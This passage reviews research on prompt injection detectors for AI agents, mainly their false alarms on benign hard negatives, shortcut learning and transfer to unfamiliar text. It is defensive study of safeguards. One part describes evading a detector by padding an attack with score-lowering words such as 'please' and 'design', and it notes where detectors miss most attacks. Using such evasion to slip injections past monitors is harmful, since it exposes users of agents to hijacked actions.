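*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (September 2026) describes a simple detector that weights words and two-word phrases, trained with and without some of the same 339 NotInject sentences. Without them, the detector trained on attacks from an email-security contest and from BIPIA, a benchmark of injections in outside content such as emails and web pages, and it wrongly flagged 65.2% of NotInject. Adding them reduced the false-positive rate on NotInject to 0.6%, but also lowered the F1 score on BIPIA from 0.770 to 0.730.

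Raising the threshold was a poor substitute for training on these sentences. When the researchers raised one version's threshold until it flagged about 5% of NotInject, it caught only 36.9% of the BIPIA attacks. Attacks and harmless sentences had similar scores, so no threshold could separate them well.

The researchers also built a larger system that combines the text detector with other signals, such as whether an email asks for an action the user did not request. They used one part of NotInject for training, another to set a strict threshold and a third for testing. Adding NotInject to the training data raised the system's mean F1 over five benchmarks from 0.038 to 0.451 and reduced the number of test sentences it flagged from six to zero, out of 113.

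This is the threshold effect from the chemistry example in a real detector. Without training on NotInject, the detector let NotInject's sentences through only at a threshold so high that it missed almost every attack. But the size of the gain depends on using NotInject to set the threshold. A developer whose users rarely write such sentences could set the threshold using their ordinary messages instead, and might see much less benefit.

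Even with NotInject in the training data, the strict system caught only 2.33% of the attacks in an NVIDIA set of injections against tool-using agents. A version with a looser threshold caught all of them but flagged 27.7% of NotInject. A detector can therefore improve greatly on hard negatives and still be unusable against some attacks at a strict threshold.

A detector can also learn shortcuts from benign words. The researchers found the words that lowered the detector's risk score most, including "please", "creative" and "design". Repeating these words before or after an attack reduced recall. Padding attacks with ordinary benign emails had little or no effect, so an attacker needs to know which words lower the score.

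### Gains on text from another recipe

A detector can do well on generated hard negatives because it has learned to ignore misleading words, or because it has learned to recognize sentences generated in a particular way. InjecGuard's main test can't fully distinguish these explanations, because Li and Liu used the same generator and prompt to write both the training sentences and the test set, NotInject. Both sets also use one, two or three trigger words per sentence. The two lists of trigger words came from different procedures, and the detector never trained on NotInject itself, but the sentences in the two sets probably have a lot in common.

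One way to investigate this is to compare InjecGuard's improvement on NotInject with its improvement on benign text from other sources, such as the hard negatives in PINT, a benchmark from the security company Lakera. The figures below show InjecGuard's results before and after the generated sentences were added.

| Benign test text | Flagged before | Flagged after | False alarms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
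| NotInject | 35.7% | 12.7% | 64% |
| PINT hard negatives | 12.1% | 8.9% | 27% |
| General benign text from PINT and WildGuard | 18.6% | 14.3% | 23% |

The gain carries over to other text, but it is less than half as large in relative terms. The classifier may have learned the recipe, but differences between the test sets could also explain the smaller gain. NotInject targets trigger words by design, while the other sets contain many sentences without them, and the generated examples had less chance of correcting errors on those sentences.

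In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) test a different way of writing benign examples while keeping the trigger words from NotInject. They had GPT-4o write benign messages to assistants for particular subjects, such as films, stock trading or Python. Each message contains an ordinary request, a linking phrase with trigger words, and a second harmless request. In one example, the user asks how Python functions work and then, "once that's obeyed", asks for a function that prints a greeting in reverse.

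Kholkar and Ahuja trained a separate detector for each of three subjects, using these messages, generated attacks and the public datasets behind InjecGuard. The detectors flagged between 0% and 2.05% of benign messages generated the same way. On NotInject, their detector, CaptureGuard, flagged 21%. Its training data included harmless messages with NotInject's trigger words, but this training only partly carried over to sentences with the same words that were produced another way.

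Kholkar and Ahuja don't report results for a version of CaptureGuard trained without the generated messages, so we don't know how many NotInject sentences it would have flagged without them. They also trained CaptureGuard for one pass over the data, compared with three for InjecGuard, which could explain some of the difference between CaptureGuard's 21% and InjecGuard's 12.7%. They acknowledge that relying on GPT-4o may have given their data that model's stylistic and logical patterns.

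Their results for InjecGuard itself are probably wrong, and so are not good evidence that it fails on such messages. For five of the six subjects, they report that InjecGuard misclassified more than 98% of attacks and more than 98% of benign messages. A detector that is almost always wrong on both classes has separated them nearly perfectly, so its output labels were most likely swapped.

An experiment could measure recipe learning more directly by training three detectors on the same attacks and equal numbers of benign examples. The first detector's benign examples would come from one recipe, the second's from another recipe and the third's from real users. Testing each detector at a fixed recall on new text from all three sources would show how much better it does on its own source than on the others.

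### What a low NotInject score means now

Many current detectors flag few NotInject sentences. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) tested eight detectors of harmful content, including their own LLaDA-Guard. The table gives the share of sentences each one flagged, and the last row adds Li and Liu's 2024 result for InjecGuard.

| Detector | One trigger word | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
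| LLaDA-Guard | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0% | 0% | 0.9% |
| NemoGuard | 0% | 0% | 1.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0% | 0% | 2.7% |
| WildGuard | 0.9% | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0% | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| Granite Guardian | 1.8% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| InjecGuard | 8.8% | 10.6% | 18.6% |

These scores don't show that the content detectors would be better at finding injections. Their main task is to recognize harmful requests, and a word such as "ignore" is of little use for that. In the tests by Li and Liu, Llama Guard 3 flagged one of NotInject's 339 sentences but caught only 28.3% of injections. A low false-positive rate on NotInject is informative only alongside the detector's recall on injections.

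LLaDA-Guard may reduce shortcuts in another way. Most detectors learn to predict a label from the text. LLaDA-Guard hides parts of the text and measures how well it can reconstruct them, first assuming the label "safe" and then "unsafe". It chooses the label that gives the better reconstruction. Because every word contributes to the score, a single alarming phrase should have less influence. Lek and colleagues trained it on 40,000 examples from two public safety datasets and do not describe using a special set of sentences with trigger words.

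The LLaDA-Guard paper compares this method with direct label prediction by the same trained model and reports better scores for the method on several content-safety benchmarks. It doesn't report that comparison for NotInject, so the training method may not be what produced the perfect score there. Despite that score, LLaDA-Guard flagged 12.1% of the prompts in PHTest, a differently constructed set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

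### Shortcuts beyond single words

Even on NotInject, trigger words explain only part of the problem. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) deleted the trigger words from the 113 sentences that contain three of them and ran five injection detectors on the edited sentences.

| Detector | Ordinary benign text flagged | With three trigger words | After deleting those words |
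|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI, second version | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

For ProtectAI's detector, the words account for most of the extra false alarms. But LakeraGuard still flagged nearly half the sentences after the words were deleted, about five times its rate on ordinary benign text. The deletions may have garbled some sentences, which could make them look suspicious. Subject matter and language are other possible causes, since 41 of the 113 sentences are technical requests and 29 belong to a multilingual group. LakeraGuard's figures also warrant some caution because Li and Liu had found that it flagged only 20.4% of the same sentences in 2024. The commercial service or its settings may have changed since then.

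*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* attributes 20% of a sample of its email detector's false alarms on NotInject to words with several meanings, 30% to harmless technical instructions, and 26% to discussions of security or software platforms. A developer who generates sentences only from a list of suspicious words may cover the two larger groups poorly.

Models can also learn to use a request's position as a shortcut. Li and colleagues measured this in chat models they had fine-tuned to resist injections, not in separate detectors. They put two harmless exam questions in one prompt and counted how often the model gave no usable answer to each. On questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, an ordinary Mistral model failed to answer 2.7% of the first questions and 2.3% of the second. After training with a defense called SecAlign, it failed to answer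 1.1% of the first and 89.6% of the second.

A Llama 3 model with another defense, StruQ, showed a similar pattern, leaving 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second unanswered. This result is harder to interpret because the Llama prompt put the second question in a separate data field, and StruQ trains models to give instructions in that field less authority than the user's. The model may have ignored the second question because the defense worked as intended. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same field, so its result is better evidence of a position shortcut.

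A detector could learn the same shortcut, because attacks often place a malicious instruction after a legitimate request. If benign training examples seldom contain two requests, a second request predicts the attack label. Sentences built around single words would do little to correct this, but the two-part messages from Kholkar and Ahuja have the right form. Li and colleagues also propose adding benign examples that look like attacks but have a different intent. They leave open how this would affect the balance between stopping attacks and answering harmless requests.

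## Tests on benign text from sources the detector never saw

InjecGuard's generated training sentences helped much more on NotInject than on hard negatives from another benchmark, but the two test sets differed in too many ways to show how much of the gain depended on the training text resembling the test text. Shire and Kim examined this more directly by training two detectors with additional hard negatives, then measuring false positives both on prompts of the same kind and on prompts from public collections.

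### The same additions on two test sets

The benchmark PIDS-Bench contains 1,472 hard negatives for injection detectors. Of these, 872 come from three public collections: 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M (real chatbot conversations), 140 from OpenAssistant and 68 from Dolly. A topic filter picked prompts about security, system prompts and similar subjects, whether or not any detector flagged them.

The other 600 prompts are curated, meaning someone wrote them for the benchmark. They cover eight themes, such as security education, guardrail design and harmless role-play. The writing guidelines required features that resemble an injection, such as a mention of the system prompt, and ruled out manipulative intent.

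Wrong labels probably don't explain many of the errors on these prompts. In an audit of 200 of the prompts, one annotator confirmed 197 as benign, and a second annotator who couldn't see those labels disagreed on only one.

Shire and Kim trained two small language models, DeBERTa and DistilBERT, on 27,093 attacks and benign prompts. They trained each model five times with different random seeds, then repeated all the runs with 419 curated hard negatives added. The table gives the average share of benign prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.5.

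| Detector and test text | Without additions | With additions | Approximate number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, curated | 48.1% | 0.1% | 289, then 1 |
| DeBERTa, external | 31.4% | 31.0% | 274, then 270 |
| DistilBERT, curated | 48.4% | 1.2% | 291, then 7 |
| DistilBERT, external | 46.1% | 39.0% | 402, then 340 |

The additions removed nearly all of DeBERTa's false alarms on curated prompts but almost none on external ones, so testing only on curated prompts would have made the problem look solved. DistilBERT improved somewhat on external prompts, but with only five seeds the change wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13).

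The additions left F1 unchanged on the ordinary test data but lowered it slightly on a separate test with text from medicine, law, finance and programming. On that test, DeBERTa's F1 fell from 0.960 to 0.947 and DistilBERT's from 0.889 to 0.862.

To find out whether 419 examples were too few, Shire and Kim also trained detectors with 100, 200 and 300. The external false-positive rate did not fall steadily as the number grew. The 419 examples make up only about 3% of the benign training data, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from many thousands. But 419 were enough to remove nearly all the errors on curated prompts, which suggests that the external errors persisted because the added examples were the wrong kind of text.

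### Why moving the threshold didn't help

Shire and Kim also checked whether a better threshold could solve the problem without new data. Their targets were an F1 of at least 0.95 on the ordinary test data and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the external prompts. Even with no false positives on the ordinary test data, an F1 of 0.95 requires a recall of about 90%.

None of the thresholds tried from 0 to 1 met both targets with any seed for DeBERTa, DistilBERT or a simpler classifier that weights words and two-word phrases. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest external false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for the simpler classifier.

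The distribution of scores explains why. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of all hard negatives scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more. Only about 5% lay in between, so moving the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 would have changed few decisions. Rescaling the scores without changing their order doesn't help either, because every threshold on the new scale is equivalent to one on the old scale.

This finding depends on the F1 target. A DistilBERT threshold chosen using the hard negatives' labels could lower false positives on the whole set to 5%, at a recall of 78.9%. The finding is also limited because the search covered only detectors trained without the 419 additions. The additions barely changed DeBERTa's external false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5, so searching with them included would probably have given the same outcome for that model, but no such search is reported.

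### What this says about model-written examples

Shire and Kim don't say whether people or a model wrote the curated prompts or the 419 additions, so the experiment isn't a direct test of synthetic negatives. It does show that hard negatives written to one set of guidelines can fail to help on text from other sources. People following the same guidelines might write examples that transfer just as badly.

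However, GPT-4o-mini paraphrased all 16,637 benign prompts in the main corpus, most of which came from public collections. Of the 18,363 attacks, 9,225 came from public datasets, and Shire and Kim do not describe rewriting those. The rest came from templates and GPT-4o-mini paraphrases.

GPT-4o-mini's style could therefore appear in every benign example but only about half of the attacks. If the public attacks lack that style, every training example without it was an attack, so a detector could have learned to flag real users' prompts. The results by source fit this explanation. DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of the prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which the benchmark uses verbatim and which contributed nothing to the benign training data. It flagged 18.3% of the prompts from OpenAssistant and 4.7% from Dolly, and the training data included paraphrases of other prompts from both collections.

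But unfamiliarity alone did not usually cause false alarms. The test on specialized subjects took its benign text from four more collections absent from training, again with no rewriting described. DistilBERT flagged 0.2% of the medical text, 1.0% of the financial text and 2.9% of the code. It flagged 25.4% of the legal text, though that rate varied widely between seeds. If the detector had simply learned to treat text without GPT-4o-mini's style as an attack, it should have flagged much more of the text from all four collections.

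There is better evidence that the detectors responded to the form of a request. Shire and Kim marked external prompts that assign a persona ("act as a..."), present an instruction as fiction or order the model to execute something. DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of those and 24.7% of the others. The difference also appeared within one part of LMSYS-Chat-1M (62.7% against 38.3%), so it wasn't only a result of comparing different collections. After they accounted for form, the source still had an effect, though a smaller one, which could reflect style, subject matter or another difference between the collections.

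Words typical of attacks are also common in real harmless text about these subjects. Instruction-override terms such as "disregard" and "instructions" appeared in 22.7% of the external prompts. The simpler classifier scored a request for help writing a system prompt that resists role hijacking at 0.85.

The external errors may still be fixable. Shire and Kim stress that they didn't try additions matched to the external text, and they didn't retrain the detectors with one source left out. Results from ProtectAI's detector suggest that better training data could help. That detector flagged only 8.3% of the external prompts while catching 85.8% of the attacks in the ordinary test data. However, it may have trained on some of the same public collections, which would make the external prompts less new to it. It also flagged 41.0% of the curated prompts, so neither set is harder for every detector.

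A developer could add the same LMSYS-Chat-1M prompts, none of them in the benchmark, to the training data of two detectors, verbatim for one and paraphrased for the other. If both versions reduced errors on the external benign text equally, the original training data lacked the prompts' content or form. If only the verbatim prompts helped, paraphrasing had removed something the detector needed. Deleting the attack from a real web page, as in BrowseSafe++, is another way to keep benign examples close to real text.

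### Leaving out one dataset at a time

PIDS-Bench reserves particular collections for testing. *Leave-one-dataset-out testing* gives every dataset in a collection that role in turn. With K datasets D_1 to D_K, the developer trains K detectors and computes

LODO_i = performance on D_i of a detector trained on every dataset except D_i.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) applied this method to 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The prompts include harmful requests, jailbreaks, injections, ordinary instructions and business emails. The detectors are linear probes, which compute a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations.

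The usual alternative is five-fold cross-validation, which splits all the prompts at random into five parts and tests a detector on each part after training it on the other four, so each dataset contributes to both training and testing. With Llama 3.1 8B as the underlying model, cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while testing on whole datasets left out of training gave 0.912. This means the chance that a random benign prompt scores higher than a random malicious one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. With three other models, AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

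Part of this drop may come from pooling the results. The 0.912 figure was calculated from the pooled scores of 17 separately trained detectors (one small dataset was merged into another), and a score of 0.3 may not mean the same thing in all of them. The threshold with the best F1 ranged from 0.01 for some held-out datasets to 0.73 for another. But accuracy on individual datasets at a fixed threshold, which doesn't require comparing scores across detectors, often fell too. On one dataset with equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, it fell from 94.5% to 69.1% when that source was left out of the training data. On another dataset containing both, it fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

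### Attack errors and benign errors

AUROC combines the two classes, so it can't show whether an unfamiliar source leads to false alarms or missed attacks. Eleven of the datasets contain only one class, so each of them measures just one of these errors. The table gives error rates at a threshold of 0.5 when each dataset was left out of training.

| Benign dataset | Wrongly flagged | Attack dataset | Missed |
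|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly (instructions) | 0.4% | InjecAgent (tool outputs) | 1.1% |
| OpenOrca (instructions) | 2.0% | AdvBench (harmful requests) | 9.2% |
| SoftAge (prompt engineering) | 4.9% | Mosscap (password extraction) | 20.6% |
| 10k Prompts (varied prompts) | 7.6% | LLMail (injections in emails) | 28.6% |
| Enron (business emails) | 17.4% | Yanismiraoui (multilingual jailbreaks) | 44.2% |
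| | | HarmBench (harmful requests) | 57.2% |

Across all prompts in these datasets, the detectors flagged 6.8% of benign prompts and missed about 25% of attacks. Much of the failure to transfer therefore consists of missed attacks, which better benign examples may not fix. Enron alone accounts for more than 60% of the false alarms.

When the training data included Enron, the detector misclassified only 0.8% of a separate sample of Enron emails. Leaving Enron out may have made such a difference because most of the remaining emails in the training data were probably attacks. LLMail consists entirely of attacks written as emails, and BIPIA, which also contains emails, is 95% malicious. A detector trained without Enron could therefore learn to treat the email format itself as a warning sign. Leaving a kind of benign text out of the negative class is especially likely to cause false alarms if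 many attacks share its format.

Dolly, by contrast, resembled some of the training datasets, including OpenOrca. Some benign text also wasn't new, since an audit found that 10.5% of prompts appeared verbatim in more than one dataset. All of these were benign prompts from benign-only datasets. The low error rates on Dolly and OpenOrca may therefore overstate how well the detectors would do on an unfamiliar source.

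Fomin also left out all five benign-only datasets, so the only benign training examples came from datasets that also contain attacks. Accuracy on the five datasets fell from 94.2% to 90.5%, which means about 60% more false alarms. The drop in accuracy is still modest for such a large change in the training data.

None of these comparisons varied who wrote the benign text, so they don't measure the effect of using synthetic benign examples. They do suggest that it would help developers who generate such examples to list the formats found among the attacks and make sure each also appears in the benign text.

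### Features that identify the dataset

A detector can do well in cross-validation by recognizing which dataset a prompt came from. In the datasets with only one class, the source is enough to determine the label. To test how easy it is to recognize the source, Fomin trained a classifier to predict the dataset from the language model's internal state. It was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Possible clues include the prompt's subject, length and layout, and any fingerprint left by its generator.

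The study then looked for features that helped the detector only because of a particular dataset. A *sparse autoencoder* translates a model's internal state into a much longer list of features, of which only a few are active for any given text. The one used with Llama has 131,072 features, with an average of 47 active at each position in a text. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a detector trained on all the data, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i, the feature's *retention* is

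r_j = min over i of w_j^(−i) / w_j.

A feature whose weight drops from 2.0 to 0.06 when one dataset is removed has a retention of at most 0.03. Fomin classified features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. By this definition, 14 of the 50 highest-weighted features (28%) were shortcuts in the Llama detector, as were 22 of 50 (44%) in a detector based on Google's Gemma 3 27B.

These percentages depend on the cutoff. For Llama, a cutoff of 0.3 gives 14% and a cutoff of 0.7 gives 56%. Low retention also doesn't prove that a feature is irrelevant to harm. If only one dataset contained attacks hidden in tool outputs, a feature that recognized such attacks could lose most of its weight without that dataset. It would then count as a shortcut, although it would be useful in practice.

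Removing the 14 Llama shortcuts changed average AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much of the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts caused the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar datasets.

### Training a detector to ignore the source

*Domain-adversarial training* is one way to stop a detector from relying on signs of the source. Markov and colleagues used it in OpenAI's moderation system to make training on public text more useful for production traffic.

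Their system has three parts. A feature extractor f_z turns text into a list of numbers, a classifier f_c predicts harm from those numbers, and a critic f_d tries to separate public text from production text. The critic's objective is

L_d = |average of f_d(f_z(x)) over public texts − average of f_d(f_z(x)) over production texts|.

The critic adjusts its parameters θ_d to make this difference as large as possible. The extractor and classifier adjust theirs, θ_z and θ_c, to keep the difference small while still predicting harm correctly:

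min over θ_z and θ_c of {L_c + λ · max over θ_d of L_d}.

L_c is the ordinary classification loss, and λ, which Markov and colleagues set to 0.01, controls how much weight the critic has. They also kept each of the critic's parameters between −0.01 and 0.01, because otherwise the critic could increase L_d just by multiplying its outputs by a large number. With this limit, the maximum of L_d approximates the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart the two sets of features are.

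Training the critic requires only a record of which texts came from production, so those texts need no harm labels. Compared with ordinary training on public data, adversarial training with these unlabeled texts raised average precision from 0.063 to 0.281 for self-harm and from 0.393 to 0.643 for hateful threats. Labeled production data helped much more with self-harm, and adding adversarial training then raised average precision by only another 0.011.

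In 2026, Fomin tried seven remedies on the held-out datasets, including another form of domain-adversarial training, and none came close to closing the gap. Adversarial training improved overall performance by 0.4 points, with a gain of 13 points on one dataset and a loss of 9 on another. No setting in the study both improved accuracy and gave stable results across seeds. The other remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, changed performance by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

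The two results are compatible because the methods had access to different data. The critic in OpenAI's system could compare the training text with samples of the traffic the detector would classify. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the held-out dataset is unavailable during training, so the adversary could only make the remaining datasets look alike, and features that don't distinguish Dolly from OpenOrca may still distinguish both from Enron.

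Removing information about the source can also remove information about harm. Suppose half of the public texts are harmful but only 3.4% of the production texts are. A perfect harm feature, equal to 1 for harmful text and 0 for benign text, would average 0.5 in the public set and 0.034 in the production set. The critic would detect that difference, and training would penalize the feature that best separates harmful from benign text. The conflict is worse when a dataset contains only one class, because the feature would then average 0 or 1.

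Fomin found signs of this overlap. Deleting the 16 directions in the model's internal state that best predicted which dataset an example came from lowered overall performance by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions had almost no effect. The effect varied widely by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

The OpenAI result is more encouraging for a developer with synthetic negatives, because it suggests that even unlabeled real traffic can make up for some of the difference between the training text and the text the classifier sees in use. But the experiment's public data contained both classes, and nobody in these studies applied the method to synthetic negatives.

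### When the benign examples include real traffic

Using real benign text doesn't guarantee good transfer either. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Their ordinary benign examples included real traffic from one Google product, data used in Gemini's training and synthetic prompts collected for other purposes. Cybersecurity experts curated the short hard negatives, while the multi-turn ones were synthetic. The study didn't compare real examples with synthetic ones, so it can't measure the effect of model-written text, but it shows that problems can occur even when the benign examples include real traffic.

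The probes flagged between 0.1% and 1.9% of short coding requests from a different Google product. The researchers then lengthened such requests to an average of more than 900,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by attaching whole collections of code. Most of the probes had been trained only on short text, and their results on long text depended heavily on how they combined evidence from different tokens.

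| How the probe combines evidence | Short benign requests flagged | Long benign requests flagged | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average over all tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Learned weighted average | 0.3% | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens (20 heads) | 1.1% | 82.1% | 0.0% |
| Highest average over ten neighboring tokens | 0.7% | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Learned weighted average, also trained on long text | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

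Averaging the probe's scores over all tokens dilutes a short attack. If 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token input are harmful, they make up only about 0.1% of the tokens averaged. Taking the highest score instead makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because the probe has more chances to make a mistake. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 0.1% for an input of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000.

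Averaging over ten neighboring tokens reduces both problems, because a short attack can fill a whole window and a single misleading token has less influence. This design worked nearly as well as adding long examples to the training data, which made training 22 times as expensive.

The failures on long inputs show that a detector can have a low false-positive rate on real traffic from another product but not on every kind of input that product may receive. A developer with short synthetic negatives faces the same risk, and making them more varied or more natural in style won't remove it if they are all still short.

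## Benign examples made by removing the attack from real web pages

Removing the attack from a web page turns the page into a benign example. The example keeps the length and clutter of a real page, which short generated prompts lack, and it has a near-identical harmful counterpart. *BrowseSafe++* describes 38,675 pairs of pages based on this idea and a small detector trained on them.

### From a flagged page to a pair

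The developers, from the AI search company Perplexity, began with pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They took all roughly 603,000 pages that the agent's injection classifier had flagged, and up to 3,000 more per day that matched one of 25 text patterns. They removed duplicates and masked personal information.

Next, they asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash whether each page contained an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Each model voted twice, and a page needed at least four of the six votes to stay.

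Claude Haiku 4.5 then rewrote the page around the injection, replacing names, brands and contact details with fictional ones but keeping the layout. Another Claude model checked the rewritten pages, and people inspected about 10% of them. The developers put the original injection, word for word, into one copy of the rewritten page and left it out of the other.

Because agents read pages in different formats, the developers also converted each page to Markdown (text with simple formatting marks), an accessibility tree (the outline that screen readers use) and a screenshot. They kept a pair only if the injection appeared in every format and a model judged the other copy benign in every format. When a pair failed, they moved the injection elsewhere on the page and tried again.

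| Step | Production pages left |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier or matched by a pattern | 1,152,315 |
| Duplicates removed | 1,092,957 |
| At least four of six votes | 58,036 |
| Rewritten and checked | 48,092 |
| Converted to all formats and checked | 33,561 |
| Final review | 32,187 |

Another 6,488 pairs use injections from an earlier benchmark, which Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025) describe in *BrowseSafe*. The developers trained on 29,500 of the 38,675 pairs and tested on the other 9,175.

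The vote discarded about 1,035,000 pages, most of them probably benign. Khodayari and colleagues searched a public web crawl for a list of injection phrases, and 15,785 of the 27,860 matching passages turned out not to be injections. Those passages came from sources such as tutorials, documentation, source code and news articles, and the discarded pages may be similar. Benign pages of this kind are natural hard negatives, since they had already triggered a deployed classifier or matched a pattern. *BrowseSafe++* doesn't use the discarded pages as benign examples. Using them would take more labeling, because a page with three votes may well contain an attack.

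### What pairing cancels out

Suppose a developer collects attacked and benign pages separately, and forum threads make up 30% of the attacked pages but 5% of the benign ones. A detector can then learn that a forum layout multiplies the odds of an attack by 6. With pairs, every forum thread appears once in each class, so the layout doesn't help the detector tell the classes apart. The same is true of topic, language, and Claude Haiku's writing style, since both copies contain the same rewritten prose. The pages in each pair differ in only one passage, while HaloGuard's generated twins share a topic but differ in much of their wording.

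The detector's training objective also uses the pairs directly. For an attacked page x⁺ and its benign copy x⁻, the loss is

L = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)).

Here f(x) is the detector's score before conversion to a probability, so a score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability of an attack and a score of 3 to 95%. BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the usual classification penalty, equal to log(1 + e^(−f)) for an attacked page and log(1 + e^f) for a benign one. Softplus(z) is log(1 + e^z), which is close to zero when z is very negative. The last term therefore penalizes the detector unless the attacked page scores well above its benign copy. The text detector uses a margin m of 0.5 and a weight λ of 0.75.

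On a page full of buttons and help text, the detector might score the attacked copy 3 and the benign copy 2, and so flag both. The classification penalties are then 0.05 and 2.13, which average 1.09. The pairwise term is 0.75 × log(1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.36, for a total of 1.44. The table compares this case with two ways the scores might change.

| Attacked copy | Benign copy | Classification part | Pairwise part | Total |
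|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.09 | 0.36 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

In the second row, the detector scores both copies as less suspicious, perhaps because it gives less weight to buttons. This lowers the classification part but not the pairwise part, which depends only on the gap between the scores. To widen the gap, the detector has to respond to something that only one copy contains. The classification part is still necessary because in use the detector receives a single page, not a pair.

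The text detector's training makes false alarms more likely because it covers only the passage around the injection and the matching part of the benign copy. In use, the detector scores overlapping windows of 512 tokens across the whole page and takes the highest score. A menu or footer far from the injection can therefore cause the page to be flagged, even though it may never have served as a negative example. Long pages also give the detector more chances to make a mistake, as with the Gemini probes that took the highest score.

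### Results on the test pages

The table compares the trained 0.8-billion-parameter detector with GPT-6 Astra prompted with a written detection policy. The recall figures follow from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

| Detector | Format | Benign pages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the pairs | HTML | 1.35% | 98.0% |
| Trained on the pairs | Markdown | 7.40% | 93.8% |
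| Trained on the pairs | Accessibility tree | 5.77% | 91.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | HTML | 14.32% | 96.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Markdown | 15.10% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Accessibility tree | 13.82% | 96.1% |

On HTML, the small detector caught more attacks than GPT-6 Astra and raised fewer false alarms, about 124 compared with about 1,314 on 9,175 benign pages. On the other formats, it raised fewer false alarms but missed more attacks. A stricter threshold reduced its false-positive rate on Markdown to 0.88%, with a recall of about 84%. Claude Opus 5.5, another prompted model, flagged only 4% to 5% of benign pages but caught at most about 80% of attacks.

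The small detector had a large advantage, since it had trained on 29,500 pairs from the pipeline that produced the test pages. Its results also varied much more between formats than GPT-6 Astra's. HTML contains tags and hidden fields that may help identify a real attack, but it may also contain traces of how the pipeline inserted the injection. Testing on attacked pages in their original state would help distinguish between these explanations.

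False alarms also led an agent to complete fewer ordinary tasks. When the detector screened Markdown pages for the agent, which was based on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, it flagged 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks fell from 97.85% to 91.21%.

### Real attacks, but less real prose

The original *BrowseSafe* benchmark has 14,719 pages and uses synthetic injections. Its developers took text from real websites, anonymized it and put it into HTML templates in eight styles. They then added attacks, inserting some directly and using a language model to work others into the text. Both the benign and the malicious pages also contain harmless elements that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields and comments. The developers found that without such hard negatives, detectors memorized the vocabulary of attacks, but they give no figures.

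Their detector caught 84.1% of attacks, and its published scores imply a false-positive rate just under 2%. The newer detector's rate on HTML is close, at 1.35%, but the two were tested on different pages and the older one has 30 billion parameters. *BrowseSafe++* doesn't report how the older detector performs on the new pages, so we can't tell from these figures whether injections from real websites make better training data.

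The original benchmark put real prose into artificial layouts. The new one keeps real layouts but has a model rewrite most of the prose, which makes the benign text less realistic in one respect. The prompts tell the model to rewrite every string of eight or more words, reusing at most a third of the original words. Menu labels can stay unchanged, but articles and comments become model-written text. The benign pages are therefore largely synthetic negatives too.

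### Does pairing itself help?

*BrowseSafe++* doesn't include the results needed to answer this question. Its appendices break down the data, but not the detection results, by the source of the injection. It also gives no results for a detector trained without the pairwise term, or for one trained on the same attacks with unpaired benign pages.

Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, made a similar comparison in AgentDojo, a simulation in which an AI agent uses tools for banking, office work, Slack and travel. They trained probes on the internal states of six open models to recognize when the agent had just read an injection. The usual negatives for such probes come from other moments in the attacked conversations, which makes the task too easy. A classifier given only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the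 texts reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

Kale and Vishwanath therefore added *clean twins*, which capture the same moment of the same task without the injection, and *look-alikes*, which put a harmless notice into the attack's formatting. The table gives the median share of harmless cases in familiar applications that the probes flagged at a threshold of 0.5. The last column is for harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop, none of which were in the training data.

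| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Instructions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual negatives | 57% | 96% | 85% |
| With clean text from other moments | 45% | 94% | 80% |
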